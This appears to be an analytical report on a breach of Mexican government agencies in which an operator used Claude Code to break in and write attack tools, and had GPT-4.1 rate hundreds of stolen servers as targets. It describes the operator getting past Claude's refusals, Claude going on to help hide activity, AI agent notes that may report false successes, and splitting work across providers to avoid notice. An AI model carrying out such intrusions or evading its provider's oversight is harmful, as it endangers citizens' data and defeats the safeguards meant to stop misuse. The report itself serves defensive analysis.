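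The comparison with a team of analysts probably exaggerates the gain somewhat. Ordinary software can search files for passwords and map a network without AI, and a skilled intruder would use it to narrow down the 305 servers before reading anything closely. A language model is more useful for material that such software handles badly, such as settings for a program built inside the tax authority or notes that an administrator left in a file. It can also explain a system to someone who has never used it.

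### How good the reports were, and how the operator used them

The accuracy of the reports is unknown. Simpson's phrase describes the form of the plans, and even a detailed plan can fail. Language models sometimes make confident mistakes, and GPT-4.1 had only the data that the program had collected, so it had no way to check, for instance, whether a stored password still worked.

Some mistakes would have been easy to correct. If a password was wrong, the login would fail at once and the operator could try another, at the risk of setting off an alarm. A mistakenly low score for a valuable server would have been much harder to notice, because the operator would have had no reason to look at that server again.

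The operator's success at the tax authority is only weak evidence that the reports were good. Claude Code was also looking for login details, and either system could have found the ones that mattered. Any reports GPT-4.1 wrote after the operator had reached the taxpayer data also can't have helped much in getting there.

Gambit has both the reports and Claude Code's logs, so it could check whether the operator went on to attack the servers that GPT-4.1 had scored highest, and whether the recommended credentials worked. The published accounts don't include this comparison.

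They also don't establish how many of the reports the operator read. Reading all 2,597 at two minutes each would have taken about 87 hours. That is possible over several weeks, but it would have been strange because the system scored the servers. The operator could have sorted the servers by score and read only the reports on the most promising 20 or 30.

The operator used at least some of the findings in later work with Claude Code, but the number of prompts is only a rough guide to how many. There were fewer than half as many prompts as reports, and many prompts concerned other victims or came before the analysis, so the operator probably didn't write a separate prompt for most reports. But one prompt could have drawn on dozens of reports.

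It is also unclear how GPT-4.1 responded to the requests. OpenAI said in February that its tools had refused the operator's attempts to break the company's rules, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of finished reports. The count doesn't show how often the model refused, because it doesn't include the number of requests. If the program saved every answer automatically, some of the 2,597 could be refusals. The model may also have been more willing to do some parts of the job than others. System administrators often ask AI models to summarise a server's settings, but they have much less reason to ask how useful the server would be to an intruder.

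## How was the work divided between the two systems and the operator?

The operator directed the campaign, Claude Code did most of the work on victims' systems, and GPT-4.1 wrote assessments of the tax authority's servers. SOCRadar and Check Point Research both describe roughly this division, which is accurate but incomplete. Claude also did a good deal of analysis, and it very probably wrote the program that sent data to GPT-4.1.

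In the table below, a point is "documented" if a company that examined the recovered material reported it, either directly or through someone else's account of the company's findings. A point is "inferred" if the named source concluded it without publishing conclusive evidence.

| Task | Who did it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first victim | The operator | Documented |
| Choosing later victims | The operator, perhaps partly on Claude's suggestions | Inferred by Curtis Simpson of Gambit |
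| Recommending targets inside a network | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 | Documented |
| Live intrusion | Mostly Claude Code, with some manual work by the operator | Documented |
| Writing software | Mostly Claude | Documented |
| Analysing server data | GPT-4.1 in bulk, Claude Code during live sessions | Documented |
| Deciding the next task | The operator | Documented |
| Deciding the next step within a task | Claude Code, with corrections from the operator | Documented |
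| Passing GPT-4.1's findings to Claude Code | The operator | Inferred by Live Science |
| Suggesting the use of a second AI system | The operator or Claude | Unknown |

### Who wrote the program that sent data to GPT-4.1?

Dragos and Gambit each found a large program in the recovered material. Dragos describes one of about 17,000 lines and says that Claude wrote all of it. Gambit's report, as Hackread relays it, describes one of 17,550 lines that sent data from 305 servers to OpenAI. Neither account mentions the other company's program.

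The two programs are very probably the same. They share a distinctive name, which Dragos says Claude chose, so they are unlikely to be unrelated. They are also written in the same programming language and are nearly the same length, and Dragos was helping Gambit analyse material that Gambit had found.

The difference in length may just be rounding, but the two companies could also have read different versions. Claude kept adding functions to the program during the intrusion, and the copy that Dragos describes has a version number in its title. Dragos's statement about authorship covers only the version its analysts read. A connection to OpenAI takes very little code, so the operator could have added it to another version by hand. But an operator who had already had Claude write about 17,000 lines had little reason to write that part without it.

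Live Science says that the attackers built the program. The operator did order it, but Claude seems to have done the programming.

If the two programs are the same, Claude built the program that sent data to GPT-4.1. Claude probably also wrote the standing instructions sent with the data, because GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have returned thousands of reports in a set format without being instructed to use it. The operator may have dictated or later edited those instructions. It is also unclear who first thought of using a second model. The operator may have asked for a connection to OpenAI by name, or may have asked for a way to process a lot of data and accepted what Claude proposed.

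### Did one system attack while the other analysed?

The operator used Claude Code for both attack and analysis. GPT-4.1 appears to have done only analysis, as none of the accounts describes it running a command on a victim's machine.

The large program was built mainly for intrusion, and sending data to GPT-4.1 was one of its functions. Dragos describes it as the central tool for everything that followed a break-in, with 49 modules for jobs such as mapping networks, collecting login details, opening databases and moving to other machines. It looks like an analysis tool in Hackread's article, which mentions only the data it sent and the reports that came back.

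Claude also analysed systems directly, without GPT-4.1, including the gateway server at the water utility. SOCRadar describes a case in which Claude found a weakness on a server, proposed and compared several ways to gain full control of it, and then made changes that helped the operator do so. An early summary of the breach, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data*, lists "operational reports" among what the operator used Claude Code to produce.

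Both systems also did some of the planning. SecurityWeek, following Dragos, assigns intrusion planning to Claude and data processing and reporting to GPT, but GPT-4.1's reports apparently contained plans too. Their plans may have differed in scope. One of GPT-4.1's could have been as short as a server's name and the credentials to use on it, whereas Claude had to work out how to carry out an attack and change the method when it failed.

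GPT-4.1 and Claude Code differed most clearly in how they received the material they analysed. A program gave GPT-4.1 the same kinds of data from hundreds of servers, and the model assessed all of it in a similar way. Claude Code examined whatever it came across while doing the operator's current task, and could act on what it found immediately.

Some accounts don't distinguish between the two systems' roles. Expert Insights says the campaign used both for reconnaissance, writing attack programs and collecting credentials. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says attackers used Claude and GPT-4.1 to troubleshoot problems, but it does so in a single sentence that summarises both Gambit's report and another company's report on a later campaign. Both accounts are brief summaries of other people's research, so neither is good evidence that GPT-4.1 took part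 in live attacks.

Dragos's account is harder to dismiss because its analysts examined the files. It says that the two models worked as "a coordinated capability" across the intrusion, from exploring networks to copying data out. Dragos lists only analytical work for the GPT models, so this probably means that GPT's analysis was useful at several stages that Claude carried out, not that both models took part in every stage.

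### Why did the February accounts describe an adviser?

The first press accounts described a smaller, less regular role for OpenAI's technology. In the Bloomberg story that Claims Journal carried, the operator turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. Security Boulevard repeated this a few days later. By April, SOCRadar was describing the automated bulk analysis, and in May Dragos and Check Point Research described much the same arrangement.

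Gambit probably knew about the bulk analysis from the start, rather than discovering it between February and April. The Bloomberg story quoted Simpson on thousands of detailed reports. About a week later, in early March, ThaiCERT, a Thai cybersecurity body, reported that the operator had used GPT-4.1 to help analyse stolen data. Gambit's full report came out more than a month after that, in April, and added the details that made the bulk analysis look like a system, including the program and the number of servers.

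The later accounts mostly leave out the earlier description of the operator asking an OpenAI model for help when Claude was stuck, though they don't withdraw it. SOCRadar, Dragos and Check Point Research don't mention it. Unit 42 comes closest with a remark about troubleshooting, but doesn't say which model helped with which problem.

The operator may have used OpenAI's models both to ask questions directly and to run bulk analysis. The February story is the main evidence for the direct questions. The bulk analysis is much better documented, because Gambit recovered the program and its output.

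The two descriptions also imply different amounts of human involvement. An operator who consults ChatGPT by hand has to enter the question and pass on the answer, while the program at least sent the questions automatically.

### Did the two systems exchange output without a person?

Software carried data from the victims' servers to GPT-4.1, but none of the accounts shows that software also carried GPT-4.1's reports to Claude Code.

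Check Point's blog post describes an automatic loop, but the company's own digest doesn't support this. Accounts from outside Check Point that mention the link between the two systems attribute it to a person. Live Science says the hackers fed the reports back to Claude. SOCRadar says the attacker "could then feed findings" from one side to the other, which describes what was possible but doesn't confirm that it happened. Simpson told Bloomberg that the reports gave "the human operator" the next targets to attack.

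This is weak evidence that a person relayed GPT-4.1's findings to Claude Code. Neither Live Science nor SOCRadar traces a finding from a report to a Claude Code session, and Simpson was describing whom the reports were addressed to, so software could have used them too. But the evidence for an automatic loop is even weaker. Nobody has described a program that passed GPT-4.1's reports to Claude Code, although Gambit and Dragos have both described the program that sent data in the other direction.

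Even if the operator acted as a link between the two systems, they may have done very little. Claude Code can read files, so the operator could have directed it to a whole folder of reports with one prompt and read none of them. The published accounts don't rule this out, and in practice it would be quite close to Check Point's loop.

Claude Code's session logs include the prompts, so they should show how much of the work the attacker did. Gambit attributes all of the logged prompts to the attacker. This is weak evidence against an automatic link between the two systems, but it may not rule one out, because a prompt sent by a program might look like any other in the log.

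Claude apparently wrote the program that sent server data to GPT-4.1, but the two models may have had little contact. Once finished, the program could have run for hours while Claude was idle. Claude Code may have started the program during some sessions, and so triggered GPT-4.1's work, but the accounts don't specify who started it.

Check Point's phrase "in parallel" probably means that the operator used both systems during the same period for different jobs. Some of the work may also have happened simultaneously, with the program processing one batch of data while the operator and Claude Code worked on something else. Dragos says the operation turned data into usable findings "in real time", which suggests that the analysis kept up with the intrusion.

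For any one server, though, the work had to happen in order. The program could send GPT-4.1 only data it had already collected, and neither the operator nor Claude Code could use a report before GPT-4.1 had written it. Two systems can also work in parallel without being connected, so the phrase is not evidence of a loop.

### What did the operator decide?

Gambit, which had the logs, calls the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation", according to Miranda (2026) in *USMCA in the age of AI*, the Thomson Reuters article on the case. The rest of the published evidence supports that description. OODA Loop's news brief, *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems* (2026), instead calls the breach the first "truly artificial intelligence-directed cyberattack" on record, though it cites Gambit for the list of victims.

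SOCRadar reports that the operator organised the project and wrote prompts before attacking live systems. The use of Claude Code was therefore planned. It is unclear whether the operator had also planned to use GPT-4.1 by then.

The operator also chose the tax authority as the first victim and told Claude to look for weaknesses there. Simpson took the operator's requests for further targets as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. If so, Claude influenced which organisations became victims, but only through suggestions that the operator had asked for and could ignore. The accounts don't identify any of the nine bodies as one that Claude proposed.

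The operator also decided what to do with the access. According to Miranda, the operator asked Claude to build the service that looked up taxpayers' information, then used it in developing the certificate forgeries. Miranda sees "a striking lack of technical literacy" in the request's loose wording. That may be right, but competent programmers also write casually to a coding agent when they expect it to fill in the details. Elsewhere, Miranda says the operator appeared to have intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity. In either case, the operator decided what the software was for and left most of the design to Claude.

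Accounts differ slightly on the operator's role in Claude's improvements to the large program. SecurityWeek says that Claude refined the program in response to the attacker's feedback, which implies that a person looked at the results and asked for something better. Dragos refers to "operational feedback", which could include error messages that Claude Code can read and respond to without anyone's help. Both probably happened, since Trend Micro found conversations in which the operator corrected Claude, and the rapid edits to another program in Gambit's log look more like Claude responding to errors.

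Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a scale of AI autonomy in cyberattacks. At the low end, attackers ask Claude for help in conversation. Further along, Claude runs commands on victims' networks while a person makes each decision about targets. At the high end, groups of AI agents attack several victims for hours or days with very little supervision. The Mexican breach is not among the report's cyber cases, so Anthropic has not placed it on this scale.

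The published evidence suggests that the operator mostly set the tasks and Claude Code carried them out, though Monterrey was a partial exception. GPT-4.1's bulk analysis could run with less supervision than anything Claude Code did, but it produced only reports.

The operator's reason for using two AI systems is unknown. SOCRadar, Dragos, Trend Micro and Check Point don't give one, and neither does the press coverage. Bloomberg reported that the operator turned to ChatGPT when Claude was stuck, which would explain individual questions but not why the operator had a program send data from hundreds of servers to a second company's model.

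## How well supported is the account, and what is disputed?

The best evidence is the operator's own files and logs. According to Claims Journal, they were publicly available online when Gambit came across them, and they included long conversations with Claude. Gambit could read what the operator had asked for and which commands Claude Code had run in response, whereas investigators usually have to infer an intruder's actions from traces on the victim's machines.

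Such material is much less reliable on what the victims lost. A log may show a request to a database but not how much data the operator received, and a copied table may contain old entries, duplicates or test data. The record also includes Claude's own accounts of its work, such as the notes on each victim that Trend Micro found. AI agents sometimes report successes they haven't had, so investigators need to check such notes against the stolen data. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), another security company's analysis of files from an attacker's server, describes some of that data, including what appeared to be birth, marriage and death registrations.

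Gambit's figures for lost records have changed more than its counts of prompts. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), which announced the breach in February, listed "295 civil records", almost certainly omitting the word "million". SOCRadar, working from the April report, gives about 220 million for the civil registry. Gambit may have lowered its estimate by a quarter or counted different things. Live Science still used the 295 figure in April.

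The reported record counts are possible given the reported volume of stolen data, but they fit short database entries better than the "detailed tax records" in Gambit's post. If the 150 gigabytes reported in February had contained only the 195 million taxpayer records, each would have averaged about 770 bytes. That is enough for a name, a tax number, an address and a few other details, but not for several years of tax returns. Including the civil registry's records lowers the average to about 360 bytes. These estimates are rough because compressed files could hold more, and the operator may have taken further data after the first month.

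### Who else has examined the evidence?

Dragos could check Gambit's reading of the files from Monterrey's water utility, but not what happened at the other eight bodies.

Trend Micro, which calls the campaign SHADOW-AETHER-040, worked from an unsecured server that it had found itself. The operator had used the server to control victims' machines. Conversations on it cover the six break-ins up to 4 January, and Trend Micro says that some of these led to data theft. It compared technical traces to match the intruder to the one Gambit had described. It also added to Gambit's findings by analysing a program, not discussed in earlier reports, for keeping access to victims' machines.

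Oasis Security's analysis, published on 6 April, four days before Gambit's full report, also dates the start of the intrusion to 27 December. Its estimate of 150 gigabytes is weaker confirmation, because the press had been printing that figure for weeks.

The three companies may have found the same server, or copies of the same files. If so, their agreement is good evidence that Gambit didn't invent or badly misread the material, but all three accounts would have the same gaps.

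Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and confirmed that someone had misused Claude, according to Claims Journal. This is strong confirmation because Anthropic could check the claims against its own records and the admission was embarrassing for the company. However, Anthropic did not publicly confirm Gambit's counts of prompts and commands or its list of victims.

| Company | Material it examined | Mexican bodies covered | AI named |
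|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | The operator's files and logs | Nine | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 |
| Dragos | More than 350 items from Gambit's investigation | Monterrey's water utility | Claude and GPT models |
| Trend Micro | An exposed server it found itself | Six, unnamed | Claude |
| Oasis Security | Files from an attacker's server | Several, including bodies in Mexico City, Michoacán and Tamaulipas | Claude |

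The use of GPT-4.1 is less well supported than the use of Claude. Neither Trend Micro nor Oasis mentions a second model. Trend Micro does list two other outside services that the operator connected to the AI agent, one for finding exposed systems and one with information on software flaws, so it might have mentioned OpenAI if its researchers had seen a connection. But the Mexican break-ins that Trend Micro dates all happened in the first nine days. The operator may have begun using GPT-4.1 later, or kept that part of the work on another server.

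The evidence that the operator used GPT-4.1 comes mainly from Gambit, though Dragos supports it for the water utility. OpenAI thanked Gambit for getting in touch and said it had banned the operator's accounts. This makes it very likely that the operator at least tried to use OpenAI's models, but it doesn't confirm that the models complied.

### The Mexican denials

Claims Journal reports that the electoral institute said in February that it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. This statement does not rule out a breach that the institute failed to detect.

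Still, the public evidence against the institute's denial is fairly weak. Gambit counts only 13,800 records stolen from the institute, and Oasis does not name it among the affected bodies. The voter card is also Mexico's most common identity document, and other offices keep copies of it, so a collection of voter-card records would not by itself prove that someone had broken into the institute. Gambit may have better evidence, such as a log of commands run on the institute's own machines.

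Jalisco's government said that the attack had affected only federal networks. This is hard to reconcile with Gambit's detailed findings about the state's own systems. They include control of the state's servers and, according to Portnox's summary of the full report, hidden malicious software at 20 state agencies. Gambit is unlikely to have confused all these systems with a federal network. The state issued its denial before Gambit published these details, so officials may not yet have checked the right machines. But Oasis doesn't name Jalisco and Trend Micro doesn't identify its six victims, so the public case against the denial depends on Gambit.

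The tax authority had not commented when the story first appeared, but SC Media, a security news site, later reported that the authority had also dismissed the claim. This is the least convincing of the three denials. The live look-up service that Gambit describes would be strange to find if nobody had broken in, and Oasis also found files it thought might have come from a tax administration's systems. If the authority kept good access logs, it could search them for the service's requests and publish the result.

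The other bodies that reporters contacted in February did not immediately comment, and Mexico's national digital agency said only that cybersecurity was a priority. Mexican authorities had still not publicly confirmed the breach in the spring, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Later accounts don't mention an official finding on whether it occurred.

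TV Azteca (2026) describes a separate leak in late January, in which a group called Chronus published 2.3 terabytes of data from Mexican institutions, including the tax authority. An official statement about a cyberattack on the authority that winter could therefore refer to this leak or to the breach covered in this report.

Public bodies have reasons to deny a breach, and hackers and security companies have reasons to exaggerate one. CloudSEK, a security company, found both problems when it reviewed earlier attacks on Mexican institutions. The institutions had disputed some of the hackers' claims, especially about the size of databases, but outsiders verified several of the attacks. Gambit's evidence is likewise stronger for the break-ins than for the exact number of records.

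### How many organisations were victims?

Gambit's victim count has been steady. Its February post refers to the tax authority and "at least 8 other" government organisations, and its full report documents nine. Higher counts appeared in early March, but they differ. Paganini lists eleven victims (ten agencies and a financial institution), while ThaiCERT counts at least ten agencies, including the financial institution.

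The financial institution may well be real. Trend Micro found that the same operator also targeted financial companies, and Gambit would have had no reason to include those in a list of government bodies. The extra agency in Paganini's count is harder to explain. It could be a body that the operator attacked but failed to breach, or a mistake in an early summary.

The total also depends on what counts as a breach. Two bodies on Gambit's list have no reported count of stolen records, so fewer than nine organisations might be shown to have lost data. The total would be higher if it included everyone the operator tried to attack. Portnox's wording, "at least nine" government bodies, is probably the safest description.

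### Why can't 195 million records mean 195 million people?

Even if each of Mexico's roughly 130 million inhabitants had a record at the tax authority, 65 million records, a third of the total, would be left over.

Some of the remainder must be companies and other organisations, since they also pay tax. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) describes the records as belonging to "individuals and entities". Others could belong to people who have died or left the country, since a tax authority has good reasons to keep old files. One taxpayer may also have several records, for example after a change of address or because the operator copied overlapping tables. Many children will have no tax record, so the number of living people in the records is probably well below 130 million.

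The number of records could still be correct, since a large, old database can easily contain more entries than the country has people. The problem is how people describe it. In its February post, Gambit calls the records "195 million identities", which sounds like a count of people, and Portnox refers to data on "hundreds of millions of citizens", more than Mexico has.

The tax authority's 52 million directory records don't help establish how many people the breach affected. Thomson Reuters lists them separately from the taxpayer records, but many of the same people could be in both sets, so adding the two totals could count them twice. A useful estimate would have to exclude duplicates, companies and dead people, and nobody has published one.

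### One operator or several?

Gambit seems to have changed its description of how many attackers there were. In February it blamed "a small group of individuals", and VPN Central, citing a March article in the security news site Dark Reading, gives an estimate of fewer than five people. VPN Central's summary of the April report refers to "a single threat actor". Oasis Security and Check Point Research also describe one attacker, while OODA Loop refers to "a small, unknown band of hackers".

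Part of the disagreement may come from the term "threat actor", which in the security industry can mean a person, a gang or a government agency. Gambit could have used the term without having decided that only one person was involved, and later writers could have taken it to mean one person. Trend Micro avoids this ambiguity by calling SHADOW-AETHER-040 a Spanish-speaking "individual or group".

One person could easily have typed the 1,088 logged prompts, which come to about 21 a day over the seven weeks. But several people could also have shared an account or taken turns, and someone who handled only the stolen data might never have typed a prompt. Overlapping sessions, or consistent differences in how the prompts were written, might point to more than one person. Gambit could look for these signs in the logs, but the public accounts of its findings don't describe such a comparison.

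The number of people involved affects how much credit the AI deserves. Many accounts describe the breach as one person doing a team's work. If four people took part, the operator already had a small team, and the AI's contribution would look less dramatic, though still considerable.

### Was the operator after money?

Check Point Research called the operator financially motivated. VPN Central, again citing Dark Reading, reported no obvious financial motive. These claims could both be true, because criminals who intend to sell stolen data may leave no sign of that intention on the servers they use for break-ins.

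The best evidence for a financial motive is that the operator made a taxpayer look-up service and forged tax certificates, both of which other criminals might pay for. Gambit's February post also suggests that the attackers may have wanted to create fraudulent identities, which people commonly use to obtain loans or hide money.

The main evidence against a financial motive is that there is no known ransom demand or sale. An operator who wanted quick money could also have threatened to wipe the victims' systems, which Gambit thought the operator had enough access to do. But a careful seller would have avoided publicity, because it might lead the tax authority to close off the access that made the look-up service valuable.

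Money is a reasonable guess at the operator's motive, but spying, political protest and a wish to show off are all still possible. Knowing who the operator was would help, but Dragos found no overlap with any group it was already tracking, and other companies have since tried to link the case to known activity without identifying anyone.

### Gambit's commercial interest

Gambit's first findings drew attention to its $61 million in funding, and the February post was also plainly marketing. In the post, Gambit argues that companies can no longer rely on keeping attackers out and should invest in recovering from attacks, which it wants to help them do.

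This interest is clearest in the post's interpretation of the breach. Gambit wrote that "no amount of prevention investment would have made this attack impossible". Yet according to Portnox, Gambit's full report concluded that standard security measures could have dealt with all the underlying weaknesses. Portnox sells preventive security, so it also had a reason to emphasise that conclusion. The two statements may not contradict each other, but they would lead a customer to spend money on very different things.

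The post also exaggerates when it calls the case one of the most significant breaches of critical infrastructure "ever achieved". The operator stole a great deal of government data, but the only victim that ran physical infrastructure was the water utility, and the operator apparently never reached its control systems.

The funding announcement is a much weaker reason to suspect that Gambit made up the evidence. Gambit shared its findings with OpenAI and gave Dragos files to examine, and Anthropic investigated its claims. Gambit later published technical traces that other security companies could compare with their own records. A company that had invented a breach would have taken a huge risk by inviting so many checks, and Trend Micro's separate discovery makes invention even less plausible.

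Commercial pressure is more likely to have affected smaller choices, such as whether to describe records as "exfiltrated" when the operator may only have had access to them. Gambit held back its full report until 10 April to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPN Central. This was responsible, but it meant the headline figures circulated for more than six weeks before most outsiders could see the detailed findings behind them.

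## How much difference did the AI make, and why was the attack not stopped?

SOCRadar writes that AI let one operator produce as much as a larger team, and most coverage of the breach makes a similar claim. This is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for writing software and understanding unfamiliar systems than for the break-ins themselves.

### The speed figures

According to SOCRadar, about 40 minutes passed between Claude's first refusal and when the operator could run commands on a live tax authority server. Gambit Security wrote in its February post that the attackers needed approximately 40 minutes to get past Claude's guardrails, the training and rules that make it refuse harmful requests, and Live Science repeats this. SOCRadar's 40 minutes also include developing a working attack program and breaking in. SOCRadar's version is probably more accurate, because it summarises the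 full technical report and gives a clear start and end point.

The 40-minute figure leaves out the preparation in November. Running commands on one internet-facing server is also much less than controlling the tax authority's network. And a skilled intruder who already has a program for a known flaw can sometimes get into an unpatched server in minutes without AI. The operator did get in quickly, but the figure doesn't establish that AI was the reason.

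The log in which Claude revised one attack program eight times in seven minutes is better evidence, because it records the AI's own pace. The revisions took less than a minute each on average. A good programmer can correct a typing mistake that fast, but would struggle to read an error, work out the cause and rewrite the code eight times in a row at that speed. Some of the changes may have been trivial, though, and Gambit presumably picked a striking example to publish.

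Dragos estimates more broadly that AI cut the development of attack tools from days or weeks to hours. It also says that Claude spotted the link to the Monterrey utility's industrial systems within hours of getting into the office network, and that this usually takes considerably longer by hand. These are informed judgements by analysts who have seen many intrusions, not measurements. Portnox's claim that AI did in hours at the tax authority what would have taken a team of analysts weeks is also a judgement, and Portnox was advertising a product.

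### How much work was it?

Claude Code ran 5,317 commands over seven weeks, or about 110 a day. One person could type 110 commands in a morning, so the number of commands is not evidence that the attack needed a team.

The software is stronger evidence that the AI made a difference. Averaged over the whole campaign, the largest program alone comes to roughly 350 lines a day, and the operator also had more than 400 scripts, or about eight a day. Very few programmers could keep that up while breaking into nine organisations. But this comparison somewhat overstates the AI's contribution, because an intruder without it wouldn't have written all this code. Dragos found that the tools relied on publicly available techniques, and free programs already do many of the same jobs.

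AI probably helped most by providing technical knowledge. According to SOCRadar, the logs show the operator asking about unfamiliar systems and getting guidance that kept the intrusion going. Even a determined person working longer hours couldn't quickly become an expert in every kind of database and server that nine public bodies use.

How much this help mattered depends on how skilled the operator already was, and the accounts disagree on this. Portnox refers to a skilled attacker, while the Thomson Reuters article credits the operator with only intermediate knowledge. Claude would mostly have saved a skilled attacker time, but someone less skilled might not have managed some of the break-ins without it.

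Gambit, Dragos and Check Point agree that the attack techniques were already known. Portnox goes further and concludes that AI made the attacker faster without making anything newly possible. That may be right about attackers in general, but it doesn't follow for this operator, because a technique can be public for years and still be useless to someone who doesn't understand it.

The attackers never got from the utility's office network into its industrial systems, and little is known about what they could have done without AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) therefore overstates the AI's contribution when it argues that they could not have navigated that route without it.

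Gambit Security made the boldest claim, writing in February that AI gives a motivated individual "the operational leverage of a nation-state". But a powerful state's intelligence service can often get into well-defended networks, while this operator did best against neglected ones. Gambit later concluded that ordinary security measures could have dealt with the weaknesses involved.

### The missing comparison

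In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, taking into account speed, scale and depth. Applying this definition to the Mexican breach would require knowing what the same operator would have achieved in the same seven weeks without AI, which nobody has measured.

Researchers could roughly estimate how much difference the AI made by asking people of similar skill to attack copies of networks like the victims', half of the people with AI and half without. The operator reportedly broke into several of the victims by hand, so Gambit might also be able to use its logs to compare how long those break-ins took with the ones where Claude did the work. That comparison would be misleading if the operator had saved Claude for the harder targets, but it would still be more informative than anything published so far.

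Anthropic's report, which does not cover the Mexican breach, concludes that the attacks it describes were familiar but their economics had changed, because AI now does labour that once required a well-funded group. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises this as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". The description also fits the Mexican case well. Cheaper attacks are still a concern, because they make it worthwhile to target organisations that were previously not worth the trouble.

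The operator supervised Claude closely, but the AI could still have made a significant difference. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate, and says a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

### Claude's refusals

Early on, Claude warned the operator about malicious intent and described instructions to delete logs and hide activity as "red flags", according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a later version of Bloomberg's story. The operator eventually overcame Claude's refusals, and Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks.

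Live Science quotes Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, as saying that Claude "refused or resisted certain requests" throughout the campaign. It sometimes asked for evidence that the work was authorised or declined to write a particular tool. An Anthropic representative also said that Claude occasionally refused requests once the attacks were under way. Portnox, which had read Gambit's full report, says the operator put significant effort into getting around these refusals and gave up on some approaches.

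The refusals therefore hindered the operator, but apparently not much. The first round delayed the attack by 40 minutes at most, in a campaign that lasted seven weeks. The later refusals are harder to assess because the published accounts don't include how many there were or which of the abandoned approaches would have mattered. Even a high rate of refusal might not have changed the outcome, because the operator could keep asking and needed only one approach to work.

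This is a general weakness of refusals, because each one blocks a single request and the customer can make another seconds later. Closing the account would have blocked all further requests, at least until the operator opened another account. A customer who carries on after the model has objected to hiding evidence seems an obvious candidate for review by Anthropic's staff. It is unclear whether any of the refusals triggered an alert at the company or, if one did, what happened to the alert.

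### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

On 25 February, the day Bloomberg published its story, Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. This suggests that Anthropic acted on Gambit's information, but it gave no date for the bans.

The other known dates suggest that Anthropic acted too late to protect the data. The campaign ended in mid-February, and Dragos says that Gambit recovered the operator's material in late February. If Anthropic first learned of the operator from Gambit, the theft was already over by then. However, Anthropic says it "disrupted" the activity, which implies that some of it was still going on. The operator may have been using the same accounts against other targets, or Anthropic may have noticed some of the activity earlier.

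OpenAI's statement is vaguer and more flattering to the company. OpenAI said it had identified the operator's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. Gambit had contacted OpenAI before the story ran, but OpenAI didn't say whether it had identified the attempts before or after Gambit contacted it.

GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports, so OpenAI may have meant the questions that the operator typed into ChatGPT, where the purpose would have been easier to see, and not the bulk analysis through the API. If so, its tools did most of the work despite the refusals.

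Dividing the work between two companies' models may have helped the operator avoid notice. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had said a few months earlier that when attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published the same day as Bloomberg's story, also warns that attackers may use different models at different stages.

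This explains OpenAI's position better than Anthropic's. The server data sent to GPT-4.1 could have looked like routine administration, but Claude Code's conversations included the name of a government target and a request to hide the evidence. Anthropic could have known that something was wrong without seeing the GPT-4.1 half of the operation.

Anthropic catches a lot of misuse. Its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or more than 60 a month, and these were only some of the bans in that period. But the number of bans doesn't show how many attackers the company missed, or how much damage the others did before they were banned.

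Asked about the Mexican case, Anthropic said it uses examples of malicious activity to train Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included "probes" that can disrupt misuse. The probes might have stopped the operator sooner. Anthropic could test this by replaying the recovered conversations against the newer model and publishing how far they get.

### Why the victims did not stop it

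The victims' own defences exposed none of the operations in Check Point's digest. Check Point Research says this is because commands executed by AI look so much like a skilled person's work that current monitoring misses them.

If this is correct, the same monitoring would also have missed a skilled person, so the weakness is older than AI. To fix it, a victim needs to notice intruders in its network, but doesn't need to recognise whether they are human or AI.

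Speed, another common explanation, may account for why nobody blocked the first break-in, but it can't explain why nobody stopped the attack in the following weeks. SOCRadar argues that going from refusal to break-in within 40 minutes can leave defenders no time to react. But the operator then stayed in the tax authority's systems long enough to collect data from 305 servers and build a service that looked up taxpayers on request. Copying millions of records also creates unusual traffic, however quickly the intruder got in.

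The tax authority later said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, The Star reports. If Gambit's account is right, missing the evidence in this review was a worse failure than missing the intruder the first time, because by then the authority knew what it was looking for. The review might have found nothing because the operator removed some traces and used stolen passwords, which make an intruder's logins look much like those of staff.

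The operator's own carelessness did expose the files to Gambit, but only after the theft. Unit 42, which studied later campaigns in Latin America, calls the basic security failures of less experienced attackers who use AI "the most reliable way to track and dismantle their operations". But Check Point Research points out that operations may never be identified as AI-assisted if the attackers avoid such mistakes and use stolen AI accounts or models on their own machines.

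### What worked in Monterrey, and what the reports recommend

Up-to-date software and careful handling of passwords limited how far the operator could spread through the Monterrey water utility's office network. SOCRadar also credits a setting that makes computers verify the messages they exchange. None of these measures is specific to AI.

The utility comes closest to a test of defences in this case, because it faced the same operator and the same AI as the other eight bodies. The test is imperfect because the operator mainly wanted government identities, and a water company may have had too few of them to be worth much persistence. Still, the AI could suggest one method after another, and that didn't make up for the lack of easy openings.

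The recommendations in the reports are mostly the kind of advice that security teams have been hearing for years.

| Measure | Recommended by | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Fix known flaws quickly, and isolate or retire systems that no longer get updates | SOCRadar, Portnox | The operator had programs for 20 publicly known flaws |
| Change powerful passwords regularly, limit what each account can do and store no readable passwords | SOCRadar | The operator reused stolen passwords throughout the campaign |
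| Divide networks so that one compromised machine does not open the rest | SOCRadar, Portnox | The operator reached 305 servers at the tax authority |
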